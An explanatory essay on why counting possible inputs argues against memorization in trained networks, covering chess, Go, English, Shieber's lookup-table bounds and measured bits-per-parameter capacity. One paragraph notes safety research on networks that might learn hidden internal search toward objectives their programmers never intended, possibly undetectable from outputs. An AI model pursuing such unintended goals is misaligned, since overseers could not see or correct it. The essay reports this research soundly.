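# The counting argument against memorization in neural networks

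## The argument and the terms it uses

The counting argument against memorization is that a trained neural network could face far more inputs than it could store, so it cannot have memorized its answers and must produce them in some other way. In chess, Go or written English, for example, the number of possible inputs vastly exceeds what the network could hold.

A typical example comes from a Google DeepMind chess study, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network to judge chess moves, and it reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people. They point out that almost every new game soon reaches boards that were not in the training data, and they write that this "rules out memorization as a possible explanation". In the same sentence, they suggest that the network has learned an approximate version of how Stockfish,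 a chess program that searches through future moves, estimates the value of a position. The evidence against memorization is considerably stronger than the evidence that the network works the way Stockfish does, and much of the trouble with the counting argument comes from treating these two claims as one.

### What the network is and how it picks a move

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a US congressional commission's guide for lawmakers, defines parameters as the "learned numerical values inside an AI model" that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The network processes an input through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them in proportions set by the parameters, and passes a new list to the next layer. One run of an input through the whole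 sequence is called a forward pass. The largest DeepMind chess network has about 270 million parameters in 16 layers, and every position goes through all of them, however hard it is.

Training sets the values of the parameters. The training data are example inputs paired with desired outputs, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. Ruoss and colleagues took the positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. This gave 15.3 billion scored moves, and the training program went through them fewer than three times. After training, the parameters stay fixed. They are just numbers, with no readable list of games or rules of play, so people have to argue about what the parameters contain.

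A small extra program turns the network into a player. The network takes a position, written as a string of 77 characters, and one legal move, and returns probabilities for 128 bands of winning chance between 0 and 100 percent. The program runs the network once for each legal move, works out the expected winning chance from each set of probabilities, and plays the move with the highest. A rule that takes a position and returns a move is called a policy.

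This program compares the available moves but never looks ahead to the opponent's reply. Ruoss and colleagues therefore describe their player as using no explicit search. We can't tell from this program whether something like search happens inside the forward pass.

### Three ways to choose the same move

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon sketched early versions of all the mechanisms people now propose for a chess network: a verbatim lookup table, a compressed table of heuristics, and runtime search. A single position is enough to show how they differ.

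White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a knight on b1 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White is to move. The rook can take the undefended knight, or it can go to d8 and give checkmate, because Black's own pawns block the king's escape. White has 19 legal moves, and only rook to d8 wins immediately.

A verbatim lookup table holds a separate entry for each input it answers and doesn't work out answers from other entries. Shannon called such a table for chess a "dictionary" of all possible positions. Each entry would give the correct move, supplied by a chess master or an earlier calculation, and the machine would look up the position and play that move. For the position above, the entry is "rook to d8". The machine needs no information about rooks or checkmate because the chess master or calculation has already worked out the move. If White's pawn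 were on h3 instead of h2, rook to d8 would still be checkmate, but the dictionary would need another entry for it. Shannon put the number of positions at roughly $10^{43}$ and dismissed the design as unfeasible.

A heuristic is a rule of thumb for judging an input from its features without examining the consequences of each option. Shannon listed several that chess players use: a queen is worth about 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or a knight 3 and a pawn 1; rooks belong on open files; an exposed king is a weakness until the endgame. A compressed table of heuristics stores many such partial rules, or many small patterns with values, and combines them to evaluate positions that have no entry of their own.

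Piece values alone lead to the wrong move in the example. If the rook takes the knight, White leads by 5 points, 8 to 3. If the rook goes to d8, White leads by only 2, so a player who considers only piece values takes the knight. Suppose the store also contains a pattern that adds a large bonus when a rook reaches the far rank, the enemy king is behind three unmoved pawns, and no enemy rook or queen guards that rank. Then the checkmate scores highest. The same pattern also gives the right move on the board with the pawn on h3, and on a great many others that nobody entered. But it fails on some boards, such as the one with Black's knight on b7, where it still favours d8 even though the knight can take the rook there.

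Runtime search means generating and comparing possible future steps while computing the answer. A searching player considers moving the rook to d8, looks for a legal reply, finds none, and notes that the king is in check. When the knight is on b7, the player finds that the knight can capture the rook and rejects the move. The player needs the rules of chess to do this, but no stored pattern about trapped kings.

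Shannon described how to do this systematically. For each White move, the program finds the Black reply that is worst for White, then picks the move whose worst outcome is best. It can look further ahead by repeating the procedure for later moves on each side. No machine can follow every line to the end of the game, so Shannon's program stops at some point and scores the position using piece values and similar rules. He also warned that these rules mislead in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the rules count White as a queen ahead, although the lead lasts only a moment. Search and heuristics can therefore work together, and a network that searched would very probably contain heuristics as well.

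Ruoss and colleagues allow that a fixed pass through 16 layers could contain a search, since transformers, the type of network they trained, may learn to lay out the repeated steps of a search across successive layers.

All these mechanisms can produce the same move and, with enough storage or time, the same policy, so watching the moves in familiar positions will not show which mechanism produced them. The counting argument also uses the size of the network.

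### The capacity argument and the novelty argument

Written out in full, the capacity argument has four premises.

1. The input space, meaning the set of all inputs that the network could receive, has $N$ members.
2. The network answers well across the input space.
3. A verbatim lookup table needs a separate entry for every input that it answers.
4. The network's parameters have room for far fewer than $N$ entries.

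It follows that the network is not a verbatim lookup table.

Suppose the parameters have room for $S$ entries. A verbatim table of that size has no entry for the remaining $N - S$ inputs, so it can only return a default answer or a guess for them. Its share of correct answers across the input space is therefore at most $S/N$, plus whatever it gets right through those defaults and guesses. A network that does better than this is not such a table. Shannon's estimate gives more than $10^{34}$ positions for each parameter of the DeepMind network, so $S/N$ is practically zero under any reasonable assumption about how much a parameter can store.

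The premise about separate entries is true by definition. This makes the argument safe but narrow, because it applies only to stores that keep each answer separate. The premise about storage depends on an estimate, but a rough one is enough for chess because the margin is so wide.

The claim that the network answers well across the input space is much easier to doubt. Nobody has tested a chess network on more than a tiny fraction of the legal positions, and the usual tests draw on games and puzzles, which are unrepresentative. A table that held only the positions likely to come up could do very well on such a test and have no answer for nearly all the others. The capacity argument therefore also requires either that the likely inputs alone are too many to store or that the network answers well even on inputs that hardly ever occur.

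The separate novelty argument does not depend on the network's size. If a network answers well on an input that was not in its training data, it cannot have recalled the answer, because training supplied no answer for that input.

Ruoss and colleagues use both arguments. Their remark about unseen boards is a novelty argument, and their claim that brute-force memorization of chess is "futile" is a capacity argument. The capacity argument doesn't apply to noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), because even a modest network has room for every position of that game. The novelty argument still can, because an experimenter can hold back some positions from training and test the network on them.

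Philosophers have also discussed complete tables, though the size of the tables mattered less to them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour and replies by finding one that begins with the exchange so far. It would converse sensibly whatever anyone typed, but in Block's view it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". He answered the objection that it would need some $10^{1500}$ strings of sentences by saying that the machine only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The capacity argument depends on that objection because it concerns actual networks. Block also noted that a smaller machine might do as well as most people do, using a fairly small store of conversations and "a bag of tricks" like the keyword rules of early chatbots, which is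 close to a compressed table of heuristics.

### The stronger conclusion

The premises rule out a network that stores an entry for every input, but they are consistent with both heuristics and search. They therefore do not support the conclusion, which writers often draw, that a network must be reasoning or searching ahead if it is not a lookup table.

Shannon's paper includes a counterexample, the game of Nim. Players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can judge a position by writing the number of matches in each pile in binary, one under another, and counting the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against correct play. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move would lose. The rule takes a few lines to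 state, yet it works for piles of any size, so the input space is unlimited. A machine that played Nim perfectly already existed when Shannon wrote. A machine that follows the rule needs no table of positions and no look-ahead beyond the move it is about to make.

Chess as a whole has no known rule like that, but parts of it do. Shannon mentions a device that Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built in 1914. It followed an explicit set of rules to play king and rook against a lone king, and it forced checkmate however the human opponent defended. It is still an open question at this point how much of a full game a player could play by such rules, and counting positions will not answer it.

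The suggestion that the DeepMind network approximates Stockfish's algorithm could mean that the network's scores come close to Stockfish's. Ruoss and colleagues measured this and found a good match, though well short of perfect. The suggestion could also mean that the network goes through something like Stockfish's steps, which measurements of playing strength or move choice can't establish on their own. Stockfish did its searching beforehand, spending 50 milliseconds on each scored move in the training data, and a network can benefit from the results without repeating any of the search. In their conclusion, Ruoss and colleagues contrast the approximation of algorithms with mere "statistical pattern recognizers", so they seem to lean towards the second, stronger reading. But a large store of weighted patterns is a statistical pattern recognizer, and it can also score boards that were never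 in the training data.

The difference matters to AI safety researchers even when a system only answers questions, because people act on its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats that influence as a concern if the system has any goals of its own in the world. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, tie the danger to internal search, since training could produce a network that searches for outputs or plans that score high on some internal objective, even though its programmers never intended this. They treat such search as a property of the network's internal structure rather than its behaviour. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, warn that goal-directed behaviour nobody specified may not even be detectable in a system's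 outputs.

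## How many inputs there are

The capacity argument starts from the size of the input space, $N$. Even noughts and crosses has several possible values of $N$. Nine squares, each empty or holding a cross or a nought, give $3^9 = 19{,}683$ arrangements. Most of these can't arise in a game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the number of legal positions as 5,478, or 765 if rotations and reflections of a board count as one. A player could store only 765 answers, but it would have to rotate or reflect the board to match an entry, then reverse that change on the stored move. Strictly speaking, this is not a verbatim lookup table, because the player works out most of its answers from entries for other boards.

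The choice of $N$ hardly matters in a game this small, but in chess and English the candidates differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, and the largest mostly count things that no network would have to store.

### Chess positions and chess games

Shannon's figure of roughly $10^{43}$ chess positions comes from a formula:

$$\frac{64!}{32!\,(8!)^2\,(2!)^6} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{42}$$

This is the number of ways to put all 32 pieces on the 64 squares. The $32!$ accounts for the empty squares, each $8!$ for one side's interchangeable pawns, and each $2!$ for a pair of rooks, knights or bishops. The estimate leaves out every position that follows a capture, and it includes impossible positions, such as those with pawns on the first rank or with the two kings side by side.

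*Sequencing Chess* (2016) still gave the number of legal chess positions as $10^{42\pm7}$, which allows anything from $10^{35}$ to $10^{49}$, and *Learning to Play* repeats an older approximation of $10^{47}$. In 2021 the computer scientist John Tromp estimated that there are about $4.8 \times 10^{44}$ legal positions, with a margin of error of less than one percent either way. He explained the method on a chess programming forum, in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (2025).

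Tromp estimated the number of legal chess positions by random sampling. If any square may hold any piece or none, there are $13^{64}$ arrangements, about $2 \times 10^{71}$, and so few of them are legal that a sample of any practical size would almost certainly contain none. Tromp therefore built a much smaller set of about $8.7 \times 10^{45}$ candidates that is guaranteed to include every legal position. He also devised a procedure for turning any whole number up to that size into the corresponding candidate, so that he could draw a random candidate by choosing a random number.

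Tromp drew a sample of 2 million positions from the set of $8.7 \times 10^{45}$. For each one, he and several helpers, chiefly the programmer Peter Österlund, either found a game that leads to the position or proved that no game does. They found 112,754 legal positions, about 5.6 percent of the sample. Applying that share to the whole set, with a small correction for positions that appear in it more than once, gives $4.82 \times 10^{44}$ legal positions, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percent. Shannon's estimate was about a hundred times too low. The higher count makes the capacity argument slightly stronger, because the DeepMind chess network has about one parameter for every $2 \times 10^{36}$ legal positions.

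Shannon also gave the much larger figure of $10^{120}$, which is an estimate of the number of games. He assumed about 30 legal moves at each turn, so a move by White and a reply by Black give about $10^3$ possibilities, and a typical game of 40 such pairs gives $(10^3)^{40} = 10^{120}$. Many of these games pass through the same positions. For example, White can bring out the king's knight and then the queen's knight, or the other way round, and reach the same position, which chess players call a transposition. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), a study of chess with shuffled starting positions, gives transpositions as the reason positions multiply more slowly than move sequences.

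A chess network that receives only the current position needs one answer for that position, however many games lead to it. The figure of $10^{120}$ applies to a machine that searches every line of play to the end, which is how Shannon used it. It is about 75 orders of magnitude too large as a measure of what a chess network would have to memorize.

### An exact count for Go

A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which makes $3^{361}$ or about $1.7 \times 10^{172}$ arrangements. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a string. In a legal position every string touches an empty point, because a string that doesn't is removed from the board. A 2×2 board has only 81 arrangements, few enough to check by hand. The 16 full boards are illegal, and so are 8 others in which one stone sits between two enemy stones and touches no empty point, which leaves 57 legal positions.

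Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, calculated the exact number of legal positions on the full Go board. It is about $2.08 \times 10^{170}$, or 1.2 percent of all arrangements of stones.

Their program fills the board a point at a time, column by column, and records only the border between the filled part and the rest: which stones lie along it, which of them already touch an empty point, and which of the others belong to the same string. Two partly filled boards with the same border have exactly the same legal completions, so the program merges them and counts how many there are. A board 19 points high has at most about 363 billion kinds of border, if borders that differ only by swapping black and white count as one. Even with this saving, the calculation took more than 250,000 hours of processor time.

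This figure counts only board positions. Tromp and Farnebäck use a rule that forbids recreating an earlier position, so the legal moves can depend on earlier moves. If the input were the whole history, the count would be far larger. Even the 2×2 board, with 57 legal positions, allows 386,356,909,593 different games.

### The positions a player actually meets

A count of all legal positions overstates what a table would need, because a player chooses its own moves. Suppose a White player always begins by advancing the king's pawn. Pawns never move backwards, so after the first move this player needs no entry for any board with a white pawn on that pawn's starting square. Its later choices rule out more boards, and only the opponent's moves increase the number of positions it must handle. On Shannon's figures, 30 possible replies at each of 40 turns give $30^{40}$ lines of play, or about $10^{59}$,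 which is roughly the square root of his total for all possible games.

Checkers shows how large the saving can be in practice. *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) announced a computer proof that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Jonathan Schaeffer's team, which began the work in 1989, solved the game "weakly", meaning they found a strategy that never loses from the starting position, without working out the right move in every other position. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved* reports that checkers has $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible positions and that Schaeffer needed to evaluate only $10^{14}$ of them, or one in five million.

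To save work, the program could skip the other lines that followed from a move once it had found one reply that refuted the move. According to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, the team also concentrated on 19 representative openings and ignored pointless back-and-forth moves.

A comparable saving in chess would still leave far too many positions to memorize. The square root of Tromp's figure is about $2 \times 10^{22}$, or some 80 trillion positions for each parameter of the DeepMind network. This is a low estimate, since the checkers proof covered several thousand times the square root of the number of checkers positions. Schaeffer's team could choose lines that were easy to prove, while a chess network also has to solve puzzles that start from positions its own play might never have reached.

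The bigger reduction comes from the opponents, who don't choose their moves at random. Most legal chess positions look nothing like those in a real game. In the chess.com forum thread *On the number of chess positions*, one contributor complained that nearly all of Tromp's random positions had "crazy underpromotions", meaning pawns promoted to knights, bishops or rooks. Players nearly always promote to a queen, and two or more underpromotions in one game are extremely rare.

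People also haven't had time to reach more than a tiny fraction of these positions. If eight billion people each played a hundred games a day for a thousand years, and no position ever came up twice, they would reach about $10^{19}$ positions, which is less than one in $10^{25}$ of the legal ones.

The relevant number for chess is therefore the number of likely positions, which is much harder to estimate. As a rough estimate, suppose each player has three plausible moves at every turn. Ten moves by each side then give $3^{20}$ lines of play, about 3.5 billion, and forty moves by each side give about $10^{38}$. The three is a guess, and transpositions would lower both totals. Still, the estimate suggests that a table could store the openings but would probably run out of room by the middle of the game. It also fits the observation by Ruoss and colleagues that new games soon reach positions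 that are not in the training data.

### Likely sentences

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are $50{,}000^{20}$ possible strings of 20 words, or about $10^{94}$. Nearly all of them are gibberish that a language network is unlikely to receive, so it could answer every one of those badly and still be excellent at conversation.

Information theory has a way to estimate how many strings are left once the gibberish has gone. It uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable a source is. Imagine having to identify the next word of a text by asking yes-or-no questions, knowing how probable each word is. The entropy is roughly the average number of questions you need if you choose them well, and its unit is the bit. If the possible words have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, then

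$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A word drawn at random from 32 equally likely words has an entropy of 5 bits, because each yes-or-no question can halve the number of possible words and $2^5 = 32$. With 50,000 equally likely words, the entropy is 15.6 bits.

If a source produces $n$ items with $H$ bits of entropy each, and $n$ is large, nearly all the probability falls on about $2^{nH}$ sequences. For example, a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits per toss. A hundred tosses have $2^{100}$ possible outcomes, about $10^{30}$, but the formula gives only about $10^{14}$ likely ones. The formula is still rough at this length. Covering 96 percent of the probability requires every sequence with up to 15 tails, or about $3 \times 10^{17}$ sequences, which is still a minute fraction of the possible outcomes.

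Shannon estimated the entropy of English with a game in which people guessed the next character of a text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) points out that training a language model amounts to improving its score at essentially this game. A common round figure from Shannon's work is one bit per character, or five bits per word. Twenty words then carry 100 bits, which gives $2^{100}$ or about $10^{30}$ likely strings. This is 64 orders of magnitude fewer than the number of all strings, but still enormous.

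The round figure is probably too low for a short text that stands alone, because the first few words have little or no context to make them predictable and so carry more than five bits each. A published upper estimate of 1.75 bits per character would raise the count for 20 words to about $5 \times 10^{52}$. For long texts, the round figure is probably too high. Shannon thought that the entropy per character levelled off once readers had seen about 100 characters, but *Large language models and the entropy of English* reports structure over longer ranges and finds that the next character in a long passage is sometimes almost certain.

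The length of the input affects the count more than any of these corrections. At five bits per word, there are only about 34 million likely strings of five words, so a table of them is feasible. At a hundred words, there are more than $10^{150}$ likely strings. A language model could therefore have memorized its answers to short, common inputs even though it can't have an entry for every likely paragraph.

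### How long a conversation a table could cover

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber did this calculation in reverse, starting from the storage and working out how long a conversation it could cover. He was challenging Block's table of hour-long conversations, which philosophers had used to argue against the Turing test. In that test, a judge exchanges text with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine.

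In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Shieber deliberately overestimated the storage capacity of the universe at $10^{200}$ bits. The number of likely conversations doubles with each bit of information they contain, so a table of that size could cover only conversations of up to $\log_2 10^{200}$ bits, about 670. That is 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. With $10^{1200}$ bits, the table could still cover only about 800 words.

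He refined the calculation in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). At 200 words a minute and five bits a word, speech carries 16.7 bits per second. If the store holds $B$ bits, and each conversation takes up just one of them, the longest conversation it can cover is

$$t = \frac{\log_2 B}{16.7} \text{ seconds}$$

The largest store Shieber imagined was a ball 13.8 billion light years across with one bit in every Planck volume. A Planck volume is a cube about $1.6 \times 10^{-35}$ metres on a side, and physicists have reason to think nothing smaller could hold a bit. The ball would contain about $5 \times 10^{183}$ bits, enough for just under 37 seconds.

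Such a store would be useless in conversation, because a signal from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. An answer has to arrive before the conversation ends, so the store's radius in light-seconds can't exceed the conversation's length in seconds. A smaller store can only hold answers for shorter conversations, which in turn require a smaller store, and the limit converges to about 27 seconds. Shieber therefore no longer needed to assume anything about the age or size of the universe.

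| Store in Shieber's calculation | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| Size of the universe, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| The same, if the universe were ten times older | 37.2 seconds |
| One bit per Planck volume, allowing for signal delay | about 27 seconds |
| Capacity limited by surface area, allowing for signal delay | about 18 seconds |
| Size of the Earth, one bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
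| One-mile radius, one bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
| One-mile radius, a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The results differ so little because each extra second of speech multiplies the storage required by about 100,000. The surface-area row reflects work in quantum gravity, which relates the information a region can hold to its surface area rather than its volume. Only the last row uses a density that engineers might recognize, and its result, 5.6 seconds of speech, is about 19 words.

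Drew McDermott (2013) notes in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that a table can save some space by recording only the judge's side of the conversation, since the machine's replies follow from what the judge has typed. If the two speak for equal amounts of time, a table of the same size can cover a conversation about twice as long. Even then, a table the size of the universe would cover little more than a minute.

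A judge can try only a few conversations, and a table might happen to contain those. Shieber dealt with this by comparing the test to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, it is unlikely that less than half the board is red. A machine that can answer no more than half of the possible inputs has a chance below $e^{-k/16}$ of getting at least 75 percent right in $k$ random trials. This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 trials and 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000.

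A random sample can be good evidence of how a network performs even if it contains only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, which partly answers the complaint that nobody has tested a network on more than that. But the result holds only for the range of inputs the tester sampled from. A thousand ordinary conversations are good evidence of how a network handles ordinary conversation, but they don't show how it would handle strange ones.

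Shieber concluded that memorizing machines are no objection to the Turing test, since any test that such a machine could pass would be too short to count as a Turing test. The most serious reply is Block's earlier answer to complaints about size. He argued that his machine only has to be logically possible, so the storage limits of this universe don't matter. Shieber had conceded in 2007 that there is "no purely logical argument" against such a machine. He instead offered a proof that has a tiny chance of error, given the physics of our universe.

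That seems a fair reply to someone who wants to use the test, but not to someone who wants a definition of intelligence. For actual networks, a physical limit is enough.

The more awkward restriction for networks is that Shieber's machine must store an answer for every query. McDermott makes this a ground rule, so a vaguely imagined set of tricks doesn't count, but nobody imposes that rule when training a network. Block's smaller machine, with its modest store and bag of tricks, would need far fewer entries than Shieber's sum requires, and it might fool an incurious judge for much longer than 37 seconds. McDermott also describes a proposal by Dowe and Hájek to add a size limit to the Turing test, so that a program could pass only by compressing what it knows about the world. A judge at a keyboard can't check a program's size, but anyone with a copy of a network can count its parameters.

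## How much a network can store and how small a table can be

To compare a network with a table, we have to measure both in bits, because a parameter is not equivalent to a table entry. We need to know how many bits of arbitrary information a parameter can hold and how few bits a table can use for each answer. The DeepMind chess network is a good example because its size (270 million parameters) and its training data (530 million positions) are both known.

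### Measuring storage with random data

A network that correctly completes a sentence from its training text may have stored the sentence, or it may just have learned English. To rule out the second explanation, researchers train networks on random data. If every symbol is drawn independently and uniformly at random, no sequence gives any information about another, so a network can predict a sequence better than chance only if it has stored something about that sequence.

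Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used sequences of 64 symbols, each drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones. A symbol carries $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits, so a sequence carries 704. After training, they had the network predict each sequence symbol by symbol and worked out how many bits someone with those predictions would need to write the sequence down. If the network gives the whole sequence a probability of $p(x)$, that number is $-\log_2 p(x)$, and the number of memorized bits is

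$$m(x) = \max\left(0,\ 704 + \log_2 p(x)\right)$$

A network that has stored nothing gives each symbol a probability of 1/2,048, and its memorization is zero bits. If it gives every correct symbol a probability of one half, only 64 of a sequence's 704 bits are left to write down, so it has memorized 640. Tan and colleagues added up the memorized bits over all the sequences, repeated this with larger sets of sequences until the total stopped growing, and divided that total by the number of trained parameters. As a check, they measured 1,024 sequences the network had never seen and found less than a quarter of a bit memorized in each.

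In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformer language models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, to measure how much they could store. On random data, the models' storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on datasets of increasing size, and separated what a model had stored about its particular data from what it had learned about the process that produced the data. The models memorized until their capacity was full. When the dataset exceeded that capacity, they memorized less of it and began to generalize. This is probably because a full network can improve only by using regularities that many texts share, which take up less room than the texts themselves.

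Networks can also generalize when they have more than enough capacity to memorize their training data. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on half of all possible division problems in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime such as 113, and tested them on the other half. For the prime 113, the training half has 6,328 problems, and an arbitrary list of answers to them contains about 43,000 bits. When Song and Ye replaced the answers with random ones, networks of this type stored 0.785 bits per parameter, so a network would need about 55,000 parameters to memorize the list.

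Networks slightly smaller than that reached near-perfect scores on both halves. By the measured rate, they had no room for the table, so the capacity argument implies that they weren't using one. Somewhat larger networks had room for the table but also generalized straight away. Only networks larger still memorized the training half first and generalized later. So the capacity argument doesn't work in reverse, because a network with room for a table may not be using one.

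### Why the measured rates differ

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter. They invented biographies for up to 20 million people, giving each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, which together carry about 47 bits. They trained the networks on sentences that stated these facts in varying wording and order, so the figure measures stored facts, not exact text.

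The networks needed about 1,000 encounters with each fact to store 2 bits per parameter, and with 100 encounters they stored only 1 bit. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven times as much irrelevant text as useful text, the capacity for useful facts at 100 encounters fell by a factor of 20.

Training time also changes the measured capacity on purely random data. Tan and colleagues measured 3.04 bits per parameter in a network of 2.2 million parameters after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000. They worked mostly with adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained on top of a frozen network. Adapters of nearly the same size stored 2.03 bits per parameter when placed in the attention layers, which move information between positions in the input, and 3.06 in the layers that process each position separately.

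Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found that networks stored only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. They trained the networks on 100,000 random strings of 100 binary digits, showing some far more often than others. In the longest runs, the most common string appeared about four million times. The rarest appeared about 40 times, well below the 100 encounters at which Allen-Zhu and Li's rate had already halved. The networks were also still improving slowly when training ended, so the training schedule probably explains much of the low figure.

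Song and Ye's 0.785 is harder to explain. They trained networks to give one random answer per input and counted only the answers, not anything the networks stored to tell the inputs apart. That may account for part of the gap, but it can't account for all of it, because Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, also counted only answers and reached 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger datasets. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues tuned the training much more thoroughly, showed each fact up to 40,000 times, and searched for the smallest network that could recall every fact.

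Basareh and colleagues also report that capacity grows exponentially with a network's width, the length of the lists of numbers that its layers pass along. This is compatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter, because their networks also keep a separate list of numbers for every name, and the total size of these lists grows with the number of facts. Their largest dataset has 49,920 facts, which carry about 700,000 bits. The network that memorized it has roughly 321,000 parameters, of which only 4,617 lie outside the lists for names. Without those lists, each remaining parameter would have to hold about 150 bits, but a 32-bit number can hold at most 32.

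Parameters also seem to use only a small part of the precision available to them. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their trained parameters to 8 bits each and lost no stored facts, though rounding to 4 bits cut the rate to 0.7 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) summarizes the range as about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The 3.6 figure is near the top of that range, so using it for the chess network favors the memorization hypothesis.

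### The smallest possible table

The obvious way to build a table is to write down every input next to its output. Suppose this makes $m$ items in all, with item $i$ appearing $n_i$ times. The table can save space by replacing each item with a codeword, using short codewords for common items. But short codewords are scarce. Once "0" stands for one item, no other codeword can begin with 0, or a reader couldn't tell where one ends and the next begins. In general the lengths $\ell_i$ must satisfy

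$$\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i} \le 1$$

Within that limit, the total length $\sum_i n_i \ell_i$ is smallest when $\ell_i = \log_2(m/n_i)$. The table then takes up at least

$$L_{\min} = \sum_i n_i \log_2 \frac{m}{n_i} = m\,H(P)$$

bits, where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the frequencies $p_i = n_i/m$. The program that translates codewords and searches the table takes up further space.

Suppose an observer tests a sealed program that is one million bits long and seems to add a thousand zeros to any string it receives. If all the inputs and outputs are different, every $n_i$ is 1 and the bound becomes $m \log_2 m$, which reaches a million at about 63,000 items. Each test uses two items, an input and an output, so after about 31,500 correct answers the observer can be sure that the program is not a table of this kind.

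For the chess network, a table of the best move in every training position has 530 million inputs and 530 million outputs. Each input appears once and needs a codeword of about 30 bits. The notation that Ruoss and colleagues used has 1,968 possible moves, so each output would need about 12 bits if all moves were equally common. The whole table would take up about 22 billion bits. If the network stores each of its 270 million parameters as a 32-bit number, it has only 8.6 billion bits, so by this estimate the table can't fit.

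But this calculation overstates the space a table needs, because most of that space is used to record which positions are in the table. The record is necessary only if the table must detect unfamiliar positions and return no answer for them. Otherwise, the table can use a hash function, which turns any position into a slot number, and store only the answer in that slot.

The hash function must send each of the 530 million positions to a different slot. Describing such a function costs at least 1.44 bits per position if no slots are to go to waste, and more elaborate schemes, in which positions share slots, avoid nearly all of that cost. So if there are $n$ inputs and $V$ equally common answers, the table needs only about

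$$n \log_2 V \text{ bits}$$

It needs even less when some answers are much more common than others, because the entropy of the answers then replaces $\log_2 V$.

A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so picking one takes $\log_2 30$, or about 4.9 bits, as long as the program can work out the list of moves from the rules. The table of best moves shrinks from 22 billion bits to 2.6 billion, well within the network's 8.6 billion. However, an unfamiliar position also leads to some slot, and the table returns whatever is stored there, so it would play a more or less random legal move.

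For arbitrary answers, no design can improve on this formula. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives the proof, which is a short count. With $W$ parameters of $b$ bits each, a network has at most $2^{bW}$ possible settings and so at most that many behaviours. There are $V^n$ ways to assign one of $V$ answers to each of $n$ inputs. A type of network that can store any of these assignments must have at least one setting for each, so $2^{bW} \ge V^n$, and therefore

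$$bW \ge n \log_2 V$$

This limit holds however the network works inside. It applies to answers that follow no pattern, since a set of answers with a pattern may need far fewer bits.

### The sum for the chess network

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the chess network can store about 0.97 billion bits, or 1.8 bits for each training position. The table below compares this with what various lookup tables would need.

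| Store | Bits |
|---|---|
| Network at the measured rate of 3.6 bits per parameter | 0.97 billion |
| Best move in each training position, answers only | 2.6 billion |
| Network's upper limit with 32-bit parameters | 8.6 billion |
| Best move in each training position, positions included | 22 billion |
| All 15.3 billion move values in the training data, 7 bits each | 107 billion |
| Best move in each legal position, answers only | $2 \times 10^{45}$ |

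Even at the upper limit, the network is too small for a table of all legal positions by a factor of more than $10^{35}$.

The case against a table of the training positions is weaker than the phrase "memorization is futile" suggests. At the measured rate, the network could store the best move for about 37 percent of the positions. At the upper limit, it could store the best move for every position three times over. The capacity argument therefore rules out this table only if the measured rate is about right for a chess network.

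That rate comes from language models that learned random symbols over many repetitions, and there is reason to think the chess network stored less. It went through its training data 2.67 times, while Allen-Zhu and Li's networks needed a hundred encounters to store even 1 bit per parameter. But Nguyen and colleagues found that networks get better at memorizing with practice. After training on one set of random strings, their largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, memorized some new 100-digit strings after seeing them once. A small number of passes therefore makes large-scale memorization less likely but doesn't rule it out.

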